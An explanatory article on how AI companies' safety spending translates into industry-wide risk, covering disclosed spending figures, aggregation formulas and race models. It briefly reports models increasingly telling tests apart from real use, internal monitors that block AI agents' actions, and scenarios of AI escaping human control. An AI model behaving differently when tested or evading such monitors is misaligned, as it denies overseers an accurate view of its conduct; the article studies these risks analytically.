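# How AI companies' safety investments add up to lower risk across the industry

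## Safety investment, company risk and industry risk

Safety investment is the money, staff and computing power that an artificial intelligence (AI) company uses to make harm from its systems less likely or less severe. Each company sets its own level of investment, but the public is exposed to the risk from every company's systems. A company that halves the risk from its own systems may cut the risk from the whole industry by half, by a few percent or by almost nothing, depending on how many people use its systems, whether its rivals adopt the same techniques, and what kind of harm is involved.

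A safety gain is the percentage by which a safety investment reduces one company's own risk. If an investment cuts the rate at which a company's systems fail harmfully from 10 in every million tasks to 5, the safety gain is 50 percent. Industry risk is the combined risk from all companies' systems. It takes two forms, because some harms add up with each use while others happen once and affect everybody.

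### What companies buy

Much safety investment goes into alignment training, which adjusts a model so that it behaves as its developers intend. Companies also pay for testing, in which staff or outsiders look for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour, usually before release. Safeguards against misuse include filters that block requests for help with weapons, for example. Security measures protect a model's parameters from theft and keep the company's own AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) inside authorised networks. Companies also monitor systems while they are running. What counts as safety work varies by company. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, includes alignment, evaluations and interpretability (research into what happens inside a model), according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026).

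Testing lowers a model's failure rate only if someone acts on the results. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes several companies that released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The report also warns that models now more often distinguish a test from real use. A company can therefore learn less from testing even if it spends more on it.

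Monitoring has the most concrete public numbers. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reported that every action by an AI agent on Anthropic's most-used internal platform goes through an automatic check before it takes effect. The check covered more than a billion decisions in August 2026 and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 actions. A slower system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a human. These counts don't show how many of the blocked actions would have hurt anyone, or how many harmful ones got through.

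### From a unit of spending to a unit of harm

Suppose a company spends an extra million dollars on a filter against misuse. The money pays for engineers, example data and computing power. If the filter works, a smaller share of the company's tasks ends in harm. What that is worth to the public depends on how many tasks the company's systems perform and how bad each failure is. For one company over one year,

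$$\text{expected harm} = N \times p \times h,$$

where $N$ is the number of tasks, $p$ the chance that a task fails harmfully, and $h$ the average harm per failure. Most techniques act on $p$. Some act on $h$, as when a monitor stops an agent partway through a destructive action. Almost none act on $N$, which usually grows for commercial reasons.

Economists of accident law make the same distinction between care and activity. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, illustrates it with driving. Care is how cautiously a person drives each mile, and activity is how many miles they drive. A careful driver who drives ten times as far as a careless one can cause more accidents.

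Safety research is a fixed cost that one company pays up front. Others can often learn from the result, which is one reason Trout expects companies to do too little safety research. Safety measures also have running costs, which recur with use. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported that a monitoring system at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covers. A rival that copied the design for free would still have to pay to run it. Product quality can suffer too. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites research in which gains in safety came at the expense of accuracy.

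### Ordinary harm and common catastrophe

Ordinary harm comes from individual uses of AI, such as when a coding agent deletes a customer's files, a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, or a fraudster gets help writing a convincing letter. These harms can be added up, and twice as many incidents do roughly twice the damage. Nobody knows the rates well. Bengio and colleagues find that the misuse of AI for scams, blackmail and intimate imagery is well documented, but that there is still limited systematic data on how common and severe it is.

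A common catastrophe is a loss that falls on everyone, whichever company's system causes it. The usual examples are an AI system that permanently escapes human control and a pandemic engineered with AI help. Summing risk across companies isn't meaningful here, because a second irrecoverable loss of control would add no harm to the first.

Industry risk therefore means either the expected ordinary harm from all companies' systems or the chance that at least one of them causes a shared catastrophe. Calculating either total from company figures requires further assumptions. Companies also face different pressures to prevent the two harms. Trout argues that for product accidents and small risks, market forces reinforce legal liability as a reason to take care. Customers who lose files, for example, can leave. He finds that market discipline is weak for catastrophes that mostly harm third parties,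 and that overconfidence does the most damage in those cases.

The catastrophe risk also need not rise with the number of customers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a single AI developer that risks a permanent loss of human control, and divides that risk into two parts. State risk builds up each month that a model of a given ability is in use. Step risk builds up with each increase in ability, because training a stronger model is dangerous in itself, however slowly the developer proceeds. If this is right, a company with a very capable model and few users could account for a large share of the catastrophe risk but hardly any of the ordinary harm.

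Gan's results also show why it matters whether someone quotes a relative or an absolute reduction in risk. In one policy, the developer takes computing power from its customers and uses it for safety research, with the most for safety, relative to what customers receive, early on. If the model starts from a 75 percent probability of catastrophe, the policy lowers it to 51 percent, a fall of 24 percentage points. If it starts from 25 percent, the policy lowers it to 14 percent, a fall of 11 points. The model calculates these probabilities from a cumulative hazard $H$ (the monthly danger added up over the whole period), using $P = 1 - e^{-H}$. Working backwards from the four percentages shows that $H$ falls by roughly half in both cases, so the difference in percentage points comes mainly from the starting probability. Gan assumes the starting probabilities for a scenario and does not offer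 them as estimates.

### What companies spend

The best public figure on safety investment covers one company for one week. Between 13 and 20 July 2026, about 6 percent of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety work. The share was about 12 percent for research that AI agents carried out. Both numbers are self-reported. Anthropic published them in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, where it also announced plans to let outside evaluators check such metrics.

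The 6 percent figure probably understates Anthropic's safety effort. In *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, Soni reported for Reuters that Anthropic counted computing as capability work when it advanced safety and capability equally. Infobae also reports the company's caveat that safety research tends to need less computing power than training very large models. The safety share of researchers' time could therefore be much higher.

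A rough estimate in dollars is possible. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimated from the prospectus for Anthropic's share offering that the company spent at least $5.93 billion on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026, out of a total computing bill of $8.95 billion. Six percent of $5.93 billion is about $356 million, or 4 percent of the total bill. This calculation applies a figure from one week in July to the six months before it, treats all internal use as research and leaves out salaries, so it indicates only the order of magnitude. Anthropic disclosed no sum for safety research in the draft prospectus, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, and described the returns on its safety investments as unclear.

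OpenAI's best-known figure is its 2023 pledge to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years, to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI never kept the pledge. Jan Leike, who had co-led the research team, wrote after resigning that it had at times struggled for computing power, and five sources familiar with the team supported his account. OpenAI's more recent 20 percent figure is how much monitoring adds to the resources needed for the work being monitored, and it doesn't show what share of the company's resources goes to safety.

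No comparable computing share appears to be public for Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Mistral or the large Chinese developers. Public staffing figures are also limited. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz cites a total of about 5,300 employees from Anthropic's prospectus, but that number does not separate safety staff from the rest. Olson's Bloomberg opinion column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, concluded from a rough staffing estimate that investment in safety roles looks like "a rounding error" beside the money going into more powerful systems. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) counts publications instead, but this is a weak measure of investment because a company can fund safety work without publishing it and can publish many inexpensive papers.

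Outsiders can observe a little better how much safety practices vary between companies. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven reviewers graded nine companies on a scale from 0 to 4.3. Anthropic scored highest with 2.66, OpenAI scored 2.28 and Mistral scored lowest with 0.33. The reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. The grades partly reward openness, and only five of the nine companies returned the institute's questionnaire, so a low grade may reflect a lack of disclosure as well as neglect. The grades also measure practices, and nobody has shown how a point on this scale translates into failures per million tasks.

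Some safety costs don't appear in budgets. In 2026, OpenAI stopped reinforcement-learning training (training by trial, error and reward) for two weeks on its latest models bound for release while it hardened its research systems, The Next Web reported. Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). At companies of this size, weeks of delay could cost more than the research itself.

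Companies disclose so little that modellers have to rely on assumptions. Gan's baseline gives 50 percent of a developer's computing power to capability research, 45 percent to customers and 5 percent to safety. The safety share would be 9 percent of research computing alone, compared with Anthropic's reported 6 percent. Gan also cites a 2024 proposal by Bengio and other researchers that at least a third of AI research budgets go to safety and ethical use, which is far more than the known spending on any of these measures.

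### The four-company example

Real failure rates are mostly unknown, so the calculations here use an invented industry of four companies, and all the numbers are made up.

| Company | Share of all use | Harmful failures per million tasks | Yearly chance of causing a common catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 10 | 1% |
| B | 30% | 10 | 1% |
| C | 20% | 20 | 2% |
| D | 10% | 60 | 6% |

D, the smallest company, is the most dangerous, both per task and per year. Of every million tasks in this industry, A performs 400,000 and fails harmfully in 4, while D performs 100,000 and fails harmfully in 6. Halving the failure rate prevents 2 harmful failures at A and 3 at D, although D has a quarter of A's business. The gap is wider for the common catastrophe, where halving the risk lowers A's yearly chance by half a percentage point and D's by three points.

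The table makes a simplifying assumption that may not hold in practice. Its two risk columns rise in proportion, so a company with six times the ordinary failures also has six times the catastrophe risk. If danger grows with an AI system's ability, as in Gan's model, the company with the most polished product could have the fewest ordinary failures and the highest catastrophe risk.

Three further assumptions determine how a safety gain at A affects everyone else. One is scale, the amount of use, which enters the sum directly. If A halves its failure rate and then doubles its tasks, it causes as many harmful failures as before. Use can grow much faster than that. Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026. Revenue is only a proxy for use, but if use had grown by the same factor of 14, the failure rate would have had to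 fall by about 93 percent to keep the number of failures level.

Diffusion is the spread of a technique from one company to others. If B, C and D adopt A's technique and it works equally well for them, a 50 percent gain at one company becomes a 50 percent cut in ordinary harm across the industry. If nobody copies it, the gain is limited to A's 4 failures per million industry tasks. The assumption that it would work equally well is a guess. D's systems may fail because of more basic problems that A solved long ago, in which case a technique built for A's remaining problems would do little for D.

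Coverage is the share of use, or of systems, that a technique reaches. A filter that halves failures but runs on only 60 percent of A's tasks lowers A's rate from 10 per million to 7. Companies' own figures need careful reading because they may cover only some uses of a model. Anthropic's monitor screens every agent action on one internal platform, but it doesn't cover what customers do with Claude elsewhere. OpenAI runs its new monitoring on its riskiest work, where the same amount of coverage presumably prevents the most harm, if the company has correctly judged which work is riskiest.

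## Rules for adding up risk across companies

An aggregation rule is a formula for calculating industry risk from the risks of individual companies. The right formula depends on how the harm comes about, and the same safety gain can reduce industry risk a lot under one formula and not at all under another. The simplest formulas assume that when one company becomes safer, its rivals don't speed up, slow down or copy it.

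AI researchers have written little about how to add up risk across companies. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a review of the literature on AI safety and AI ethics, found only six papers connecting the two fields that addressed the theme "Individual safety does not establish collective safety". Most of the formulas come from economists writing about city walls, computer networks and airline baggage.

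### The sum for ordinary harm

Ordinary harm needs only a weighted sum. If company $i$ has a share $s_i$ of all use and fails harmfully at the rate $p_i$, the failure rate of the whole industry is

$$R = \sum_i s_i\,p_i.$$

In the four-company example, A contributes 0.4 × 10 = 4 harmful failures per million industry tasks, B contributes 3, C 4 and D 6, for a total of 17. If every company cuts its failure rate by 10 percent, the total also falls by 10 percent, to 15.3. If A and B halve their failure rates and the others stay the same, the total falls to 13.5. If only D cuts its rate, by one sixth from 60 to 50, the total falls to 16.

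Counting failures this way treats them all as equally bad. Suppose A sells agents that manage databases, D sells a chatbot, and an average failure at A does ten times as much damage as one at D. Then A accounts for 40 units of harm and D for 6, so D no longer looks like the more dangerous company. Severity figures for each company would show which one does more harm, but researchers barely know the overall failure rates.

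### Catastrophes that any one company can cause

The chance that at least one company causes a common catastrophe is easiest to work out from the chance that nobody does. Company $i$ gets through the year safely with probability $1 - p_i$. If the companies fail independently of one another, these probabilities multiply, so

$$P_{\text{any}} = 1 - \prod_i (1 - p_i).$$

For the four companies, the chance of a safe year is 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.94, or about 90.3 percent, which leaves a catastrophe risk of 9.7 percent. Adding the four risks would give 10 percent, which is slightly too high because it double-counts years in which two companies would each have caused the catastrophe.

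An airline that screens its own baggage can still lose a plane to a bomb in a bag transferred from another airline. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) models this risk. A bomb in a transferred bag destroyed Pan Am flight 103 in 1988. Kunreuther and Heal note that this one attack was enough to put the airline out of business, so they assume that several security failures do no more damage than one.

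In their numerical example, an airline that doesn't screen has a 10 percent chance of a bomb in its own baggage and a 20 percent chance of receiving one from a rival that doesn't screen. A bomb causes a loss of 1,000. Screening is worth 100 to an airline if its rival also screens, but only 80 if the rival doesn't, because a fifth of the time the rival's bag would have destroyed the plane anyway. At a price of 95, screening is therefore worth buying only if the rival also screens.

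The same discount applies to A. If A removed its 1 percent risk, industry risk would fall by 0.91 percentage points, because in about 9 percent of years B, C or D would cause the catastrophe anyway. *You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003) extended the analysis to unequal agents that, like these four companies, face an event that can happen only once.

The three improvements had very different effects on ordinary harm, but they lower the risk of catastrophe by almost the same amount. Cutting every company's risk by 10 percent, halving the risk at A and B, or cutting D's risk by one sixth lowers the catastrophe risk from 9.7 to 8.8 percent. Each improvement takes a total of one percentage point off the companies' separate risks, and when those risks are small, the catastrophe risk depends almost entirely on their sum.

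The best place to invest therefore depends on the harm. For ordinary harm, halving the rates at A and B prevents 3.5 failures per million tasks, while the improvement at D prevents only 1. For the catastrophe, the two options are equally effective, so the cheaper one is better. A one-sixth cut in risk at a careless company may well cost less than halving the risk at two fairly careful ones. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives some support for this, since it concludes that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. If careless companies account for a large part of those incidents, which is a guess, they could improve a lot without any new research.

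People who think catastrophe is likely should expect less from any single company's efforts. Suppose each of the four companies had a 50 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. Industry risk would be 93.8 percent, and if every company cut its own risk by 10 percent, industry risk would fall only to 90.8 percent. If instead one company became perfectly safe, industry risk would still be 87.5 percent.

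The product formula has a rival. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modelled companies racing to develop a dangerous technology and used two different assumptions about disaster. In their base case every company carries an independent risk, as above. In the alternative, only the company that wins the race can cause a disaster. If $q_i$ is company $i$'s chance of winning and $p_i$ is the chance that it causes a disaster if it wins, industry risk is

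$$P_{\text{winner}} = \sum_i q_i\,p_i.$$

If each company's chance of winning equalled its share of use, the four companies' combined risk would be 1.7 percent instead of 9.7 percent. D would matter much less, because it would probably lose. Jensen and colleagues report that their first two results hold under both assumptions, but that later results, about which company to subsidise, are sensitive to the choice of assumption.

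The winner-only formula makes sense if the danger comes from a system far ahead of the others and nobody loses control of a weaker one first. If several companies run systems of similar ability at the same time for years, the product formula fits better.

### Weakest link and best shot

A public good is something that everyone can benefit from without leaving less for others, such as clean air. Economists traditionally assumed that people's contributions to a public good simply add up. In 1983 Jack Hirshleifer analysed two alternatives, weakest link and best shot. In a correction to that article, Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, wrote the weakest-link rule as

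$$X = \min_i x_i,$$

where $x_i$ is what person $i$ contributes and $X$ is the amount that everybody gets. Best shot replaces the minimum with the maximum.

Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* uses a walled city to illustrate three ways that individual efforts can combine. If the wall's strength depends on the combined work of all the builders, their efforts add up. If the wall varies in height and attackers climb over at the lowest point, the city's safety depends on the laziest builder. If there are several walls and only the highest matters, the city's safety depends on the best builder.

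Under the weakest-link rule, industry risk equals the highest of the four companies' risks, which is D's 6 percent. If A and B halve their risk, industry risk stays the same, but D's one-sixth cut lowers it to 5 percent. Under the best-shot rule, industry risk equals the lowest company risk, which is 1 percent. D's cut then has no effect, and halving the risk at either A or B lowers industry risk to 0.5 percent.

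In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) ask how far lessons from climate change, nuclear safety and global health carry over to AI. They apply the weakest-link rule to basic safety capabilities and monitoring because, they argue, unsafe development anywhere could put everyone at risk, much as a disease that starts in one country can spread to others.

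The weakest-link rule may fit deliberate misuse even better. Someone determined to get help with a weapon can try one system after another until one answers, so A's filter protects the public only if every other capable system also refuses. An open-weight model, whose published parameters anyone can run or alter, makes the problem worse because its developer can't recall it. But if D's model knows too little to help with a weapon, its missing filter does no harm. The weakest link is therefore the worst-guarded company among those with capable enough models.

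Casual misuse is different, because many people give up after a refusal. If A's filter stops 100 fraudsters and 30 of them succeed with D's system instead, the filter has prevented 70 frauds. That result lies between 100, the answer under the sum rule, and zero, the answer under the weakest-link rule.

The best-shot rule suits discoveries such as formal verification (mathematical proof that a system behaves as specified) and techniques for making systems more robust, which Blomquist and colleagues suggest as examples because one success could serve everybody. But a discovery protects D's users only after D has paid to put it into practice. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes a gap between the state of the art and the state of practice, and argues that better methods won't close it without stronger incentives and accountability. To the extent that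 this is right, research follows the best-shot rule only up to publication, after which the sum or weakest-link rule applies.

Intermediate cases have a formula of their own. Cornes and Hartley (2006) analysed public goods using a generalised form of what economists call a constant-elasticity function. Its simplest version is

$$X = \Big(\sum_i x_i^{\rho}\Big)^{1/\rho}.$$

With $\rho = 1$, contributions add up. As $\rho$ becomes very negative, $X$ approaches the smallest contribution, and as $\rho$ becomes very large, $X$ approaches the largest. Many arguments about whether to help the leaders or the laggards are in effect arguments about $\rho$, but there seems to be no estimate of $\rho$ for AI safety.

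### Thresholds

Some harms occur only when several companies fail at once. A hospital that can switch from one company's model to another's loses the service only if both are down. Under a threshold rule, harm occurs only when at least $k$ of the $n$ companies fail. Setting $k = 1$ gives the product formula above.

If harm in the four-company example required at least two companies to fail independently in the same year, the yearly risk would be 0.28 percent, or about one year in 350. If each company cut its own risk by 10 percent, the yearly risk would fall by 19 percent, to 0.23 percent. The fall is almost twice the cut at each company because the chance of two companies both failing is the product of their individual risks, and each of those is a tenth smaller.

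Thresholds can also apply to protection. Suppose companies could detect a coordinated attack only by pooling records from at least 80 percent of all use. A and B together have 70 percent, so they would detect nothing. Adding D's 10 percent would reach the threshold, although its records are no better than anyone else's. Blomquist and colleagues describe a similar case, which they call aggregate effort, where only broad participation reaches the target. Their precedent is the regulation of ozone-depleting chemicals in aerosols, which needed both producing and consuming countries to take part. Their example for AI is shared standards for safety assessment, and they warn that developers may move to places with lighter rules.

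The table applies each rule to the same three improvements. The top row gives harmful failures per million tasks, and the other rows give the chance of a catastrophe.

| Rule | Start | 10% gain everywhere | A and B halve their risk | D cuts its risk by one sixth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use-weighted sum | 17 | 15.3 | 13.5 | 16 |
| Any one company | 9.7% | 8.8% | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Race winner only | 1.7% | 1.53% | 1.35% | 1.6% |
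| Weakest link | 6% | 5.4% | 6% | 5% |
| Best shot | 1% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 1% |
| At least two companies | 0.28% | 0.23% | 0.20% | 0.24% |

Halving the risk at A and B does best under four of the six rules but doesn't help under weakest link. The 10 percent gain at all four companies helps under every rule, which makes it attractive to anyone who doesn't know which rule applies. However, the table leaves out cost, and having to organise the gain at four companies could make it the most expensive of the three options.

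### The arithmetic of scale

Growth in use can outweigh a safety gain across the industry, just as it can at company A alone. If every company makes a 10 percent safety gain while use doubles, 30.6 harmful failures occur for every 17 before, so total ordinary harm rises by 80 percent.

For failures so serious that even one matters, the calculation resembles the one for catastrophes, with tasks in place of companies. If each of $N$ tasks fails independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one failure is

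$$1 - (1 - p)^N.$$

At one failure per billion tasks and a billion tasks a day, the chance of at least one failure is 63 percent a day. (Many small, independent chances that average one event in total always give about 63 percent. In Kunreuther and Heal's model, the same number is the largest share of its possible loss that an airline can expect to suffer because of a very large number of unscreened rivals.) A tenfold safety gain lowers the daily chance to 9.5 percent and lengthens the average wait for a failure from one day to ten, but the chance over 30 days is still 95 percent. To keep the chance below 1 percent over a year at this volume, the rate would have to be about one failure in 36 trillion tasks.

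A billion tasks a day is plausible. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) puts the use of deployed language models at billions of queries daily, while a typical test set contains hundreds or thousands. A model that failed in 0.3 percent of tasks would have about a one in twenty chance of completing a 1,000-task test without a failure. Deployed on a billion tasks a day, the same model would fail three million of them.

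Real queries also differ greatly in how dangerous they are, so Jones and colleagues give each one its own probability $p_i$ of producing a harmful answer and define aggregate risk as $1 - \prod_i (1 - p_i)$. Most of the danger often comes from a few queries. If one query in a million always produced a harmful answer and the rest never did, a test of 1,000 queries would almost certainly include no harmful ones, but a billion daily queries would include about a thousand.

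To estimate such risks before release, they sampled many questions meant to extract instructions for making dangerous substances and measured how likely each was to succeed. They then used the trend among the ten most successful questions to predict the worst results in a much larger set. When they used 900 queries to predict the risk at 90,000, 86 percent of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Such forecasts can help a developer decide whether to release a model, but a billion queries is about ten thousand times more than 90,000, and the trend may not hold that far.

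For a common catastrophe, $N$ is the number of tasks only if every task carries a tiny chance of disaster. If the danger is the step risk in Gan's model, $N$ is the number of training runs that produce a more capable AI model.

### Common causes

The product formula assumes that companies fail independently, but their systems have a lot in common. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) describes reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, as a default technique for many language models. If the technique fails under some condition, it could fail at several companies at once.

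If four companies each have a 2 percent yearly chance of causing a catastrophe and they fail independently, the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe in a given year is $1 - 0.98^4$, or 7.8 percent. If a common cause makes all of them fail in the same years, the chance is 2 percent. So when any single company can cause the disaster, a common cause lowers industry risk because the failures are concentrated in fewer years.

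But when all the companies fail together, none is left as a backup. Suppose one safe company's systems could contain the damage or take over the work, so that the public suffers only if all four companies fail. The chance of that is about one in 6 million a year if the failures are independent, but one in 50 if they have a common cause.

Most of this damage occurs even when companies share only part of their risk. If about half of each company's 2 percent chance of failure comes from a shared flaw and the rest from its own mistakes, the chance that at least one fails drops from 7.8 to 4.9 percent. The chance that all four fail rises to about 1 percent, some 60,000 times the figure for independent companies.

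Dung and Mai make the same calculation for layers of protection inside a single system. Ten safeguards that each fail 10 percent of the time would all fail together once in 10 billion cases if they were independent. If they always fail under the same conditions, the risk is 10 percent, the same as with one safeguard. Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques against seven general conditions for failure, such as a sudden jump in AI capabilities or an unwillingness to accept the tradeoffs that safety requires, and tentatively concluded that the techniques share many of them. The comparison was theoretical and did not measure actual failures, so experiments would have to determine how strongly the errors of real models coincide.

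Dependence between companies also explains how the rules are related. Suppose all four companies in the main example face a common test each year, which D fails 6 percent of the time, C 2 percent, and A and B 1 percent, and that whenever a safer company fails, the less safe ones fail too. The chance that at least one fails is then 6 percent, the same as D's risk, as under weakest link. The chance that all four fail is 1 percent, as under best shot. Common causes can therefore lower the catastrophe risk from 9.7 to 6 percent but no further, because D still fails 6 percent of the time.

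This complicates the case for diffusion. Suppose the four companies with a 2 percent risk each replace their separate methods with a better common one, which halves each company's risk to 1 percent but makes them all fail together. The chance that at least one causes a catastrophe falls from 7.8 to 1 percent, but the chance that all fail at once rises from one in 6 million to one in 100. If the harm is a loss of control that no other system could reverse, adopting the common method is clearly worthwhile. It is much less attractive for a bank or hospital that relies on switching between suppliers.

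For ordinary harm, common causes leave the expected total unchanged at 17 failures per million tasks, but they make failures cluster, with many at once after long quiet periods. An insurer can therefore go bankrupt in one bad year even if it has priced the average correctly.

### Safety as a public good

All these formulas measure what a safety gain is worth to everyone, but a company deciding how much to invest compares the cost with what the gain is worth to itself. Blomquist and colleagues argue that markets may provide too little AI safety because the company pays for the safety measures but cannot capture all of the benefit. Each company can also hope to benefit from the others' investments without paying.

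The size of the shortfall depends on the aggregation rule. In Varian's model, each participant $i$ values a working system at $v_i$, and the chance that the system works rises with effort, but each extra unit helps less than the last. When efforts add up, a participant stops once the next unit would cost more than the benefit to that participant alone. The best outcome for the whole group requires effort to continue until the next unit would cost more than the benefit to all participants combined. With four identical companies, each company gets a quarter of the total benefit from its effort, and the gap widens as more companies join.

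Under weakest link with identical participants, Varian finds no such gap. Extra effort by one participant is wasted unless the others match it, so each has reason to do as much as the rest. Many other outcomes are stable, including one with no effort at all, and Varian follows Hirshleifer in treating the best stable outcome as the likely one. When participants differ, the one with the least to gain relative to its costs sets the level for all.

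The reassuring result doesn't apply well to AI, because in Varian's model everyone who benefits from the system also helps keep it reliable. Most of the people an AI catastrophe would hurt don't work for an AI company and contribute no effort to keeping AI safe, so even four identical companies in perfect agreement would invest too little from the public's point of view.

The public-good label also covers things that differ in how easily companies can share them. Safety knowledge can spread to everyone at little cost, but Blomquist and colleagues point out that computing power, research funding and skilled staff cannot, because one company's use leaves less for others.

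They also raise three objections to the label. It can dilute responsibility, since leading developers can more easily disown a problem that belongs to everybody. It can discourage private research if companies expect to have to give away results they paid for. And some safety work makes systems more capable. Testing protocols, incident response and shutdown mechanisms are fairly easy to separate from capability research, but Blomquist and colleagues find that alignment research and methods for supervising very capable systems are much harder to separate. If A shares such a method and D uses it to build a stronger model, D's risk could rise. None of the formulas above allow for one company's safety investment raising another's risk.

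*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, describes the modelling of combined risk as a public good. Everyone would benefit from better models of losses that strike many firms at once, but no single firm has enough reason to pay for them. The proposal relies on insurers to do this work. Insurers lose money when many claims arrive together, so they have a strong incentive to model the shared causes of ordinary harm. Their incentive to model shared catastrophes is weaker, because an insurer cannot lose more than everything it owns, however large the damage.

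## Race models: how rivals respond to a safety gain

When one company becomes safer, its rivals may react. In the four-company example, halving A's yearly chance of causing a common catastrophe lowers industry risk from 9.7 to 9.3 percent. If D then hurries to keep up and its chance rises from 6 to 6.5 percent, industry risk returns to 9.7 percent. A's reduction in ordinary harm is harder to cancel because D has few customers. D's failure rate would have to rise by a third, from 60 to 80 per million tasks, to offset the 2 failures that A prevents.

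An offsetting response is a change in behaviour, such as faster development, that cancels part of a safety gain. Economists and political scientists study these responses with race models, in which each competitor chooses how fast to go and how careful to be. They look for a Nash equilibrium, where no competitor could do better by changing only its own choices, and compare the risk at equilibrium before and after a safety gain. None of these models uses data on how AI companies have reacted to each other.

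### Cutting corners to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability $c$, a random number between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is $c - s$, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1 - s$. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at $1 - e$. The number $e$, called enmity, runs from 0 (the team doesn't care who wins) to 1 (losing is as bad as a disaster).

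Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. A team that shaves a small amount $\varepsilon$ off its safety raises its chance of winning by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and winning instead of losing is worth $s \times e$ to it. The cost is an extra chance $\varepsilon$ of disaster in the one race in $n$ that it would have won anyway. The gain and the cost balance when

$$s = \frac{\mu}{en}, \qquad \text{so that disaster risk} = 1 - \frac{\mu}{en}.$$

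If $\mu$ is larger than $en$, every team chooses complete safety. With four teams, enmity $e = 1$ and $\mu = 1$, each team chooses a safety level of 0.25 and the risk is 75 percent. Reducing the number of teams to two, or halving the enmity between the four, would lower the risk to 50 percent.

Armstrong and colleagues' formula can be applied to a safety breakthrough, though they didn't model one. Suppose a new technique halves the speed a team must give up to reach any given level of safety. This affects the teams' choices in the same way as doubling $\mu$, so the four teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and the risk falls from 75 to 50 percent. They give up exactly as much speed as before and get twice the safety, so their response offsets none of the gain. Other assumptions about how safety trades off against speed give much less reassuring results.

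Enmity may be easier to change than the technology. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to this model a pledge by companies to give a share of any extremely large profits to good causes if they win. If the companies valued those donations as highly as winning, pledging half the profits would halve their effective enmity. For four companies that know each other's capabilities, again with $e = 1$ and $\mu = 1$, that lowers the risk from 80 to 61 percent. The pledge takes effect only once every competitor has signed, so no company is bound to share its profits while a rival is free to keep them all.

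### What rivals know about each other

The four teams' risk is 75 percent when they know nothing about capabilities, and it rises to 80 percent if they learn either their own or everyone's. When capabilities are public, the leading team's safety level equals its lead over the runner-up divided by the enmity $e$, so risk is higher in a close race. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the largest risks. At half the enmity, the risk is 61 percent with public knowledge and 68 percent with private knowledge, but still lowest, at 50 percent, with no knowledge. Armstrong and colleagues regard this as an information hazard, a case where knowing more makes everyone worse off. Their result seems to imply that AI companies should keep their progress secret.

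Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, in *Information in risky technology races*, argue that the result depends on two unrealistic assumptions. One is that the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. They replace this with a "decisiveness" setting, which controls how much a lead improves the chance of winning. When decisiveness is low, luck matters so much that nobody gains from cutting corners, and the race is perfectly safe. As decisiveness rises, private knowledge is the most dangerous condition at first, and public knowledge overtakes it only when the race is highly decisive.

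They also challenge the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If losers also contribute to the risk, weaker competitors take more care, because their precautions matter even when they lose. But each competitor also has more reason to rely on the others' precautions, and this effect is stronger, so risk rises. In the four-company example, this response would probably widen the gap between the winner-only rule and the product formula.

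Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, also favour openness, but for a different reason. They study whether two companies can hold each other to a slow pace. If a company can hide new capabilities until it releases them, it can build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes it more tempting to abandon the slow pace. The case for secrecy therefore holds only if the race is highly decisive and the competitors couldn't have restrained each other anyway. Emery-Xu and colleagues tentatively favour public knowledge while progress is still uncertain, and they warn against relying too heavily on any one model, including theirs.

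### Shared safety insights

Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* describes a scenario in which researchers find a cheap way to make many AI systems behave as intended and every company learns of it, yet several years later the systems in use are as risky as before. A model of the tradeoff between safety and performance by Trager, Bova, Emery-Xu, Stafford and Dafoe explains how this could happen. In the model, each level of safety has a maximum level of performance that a company can reach. A safety insight lets the company either keep its performance and become safer, or accept the old risk and build something more capable.

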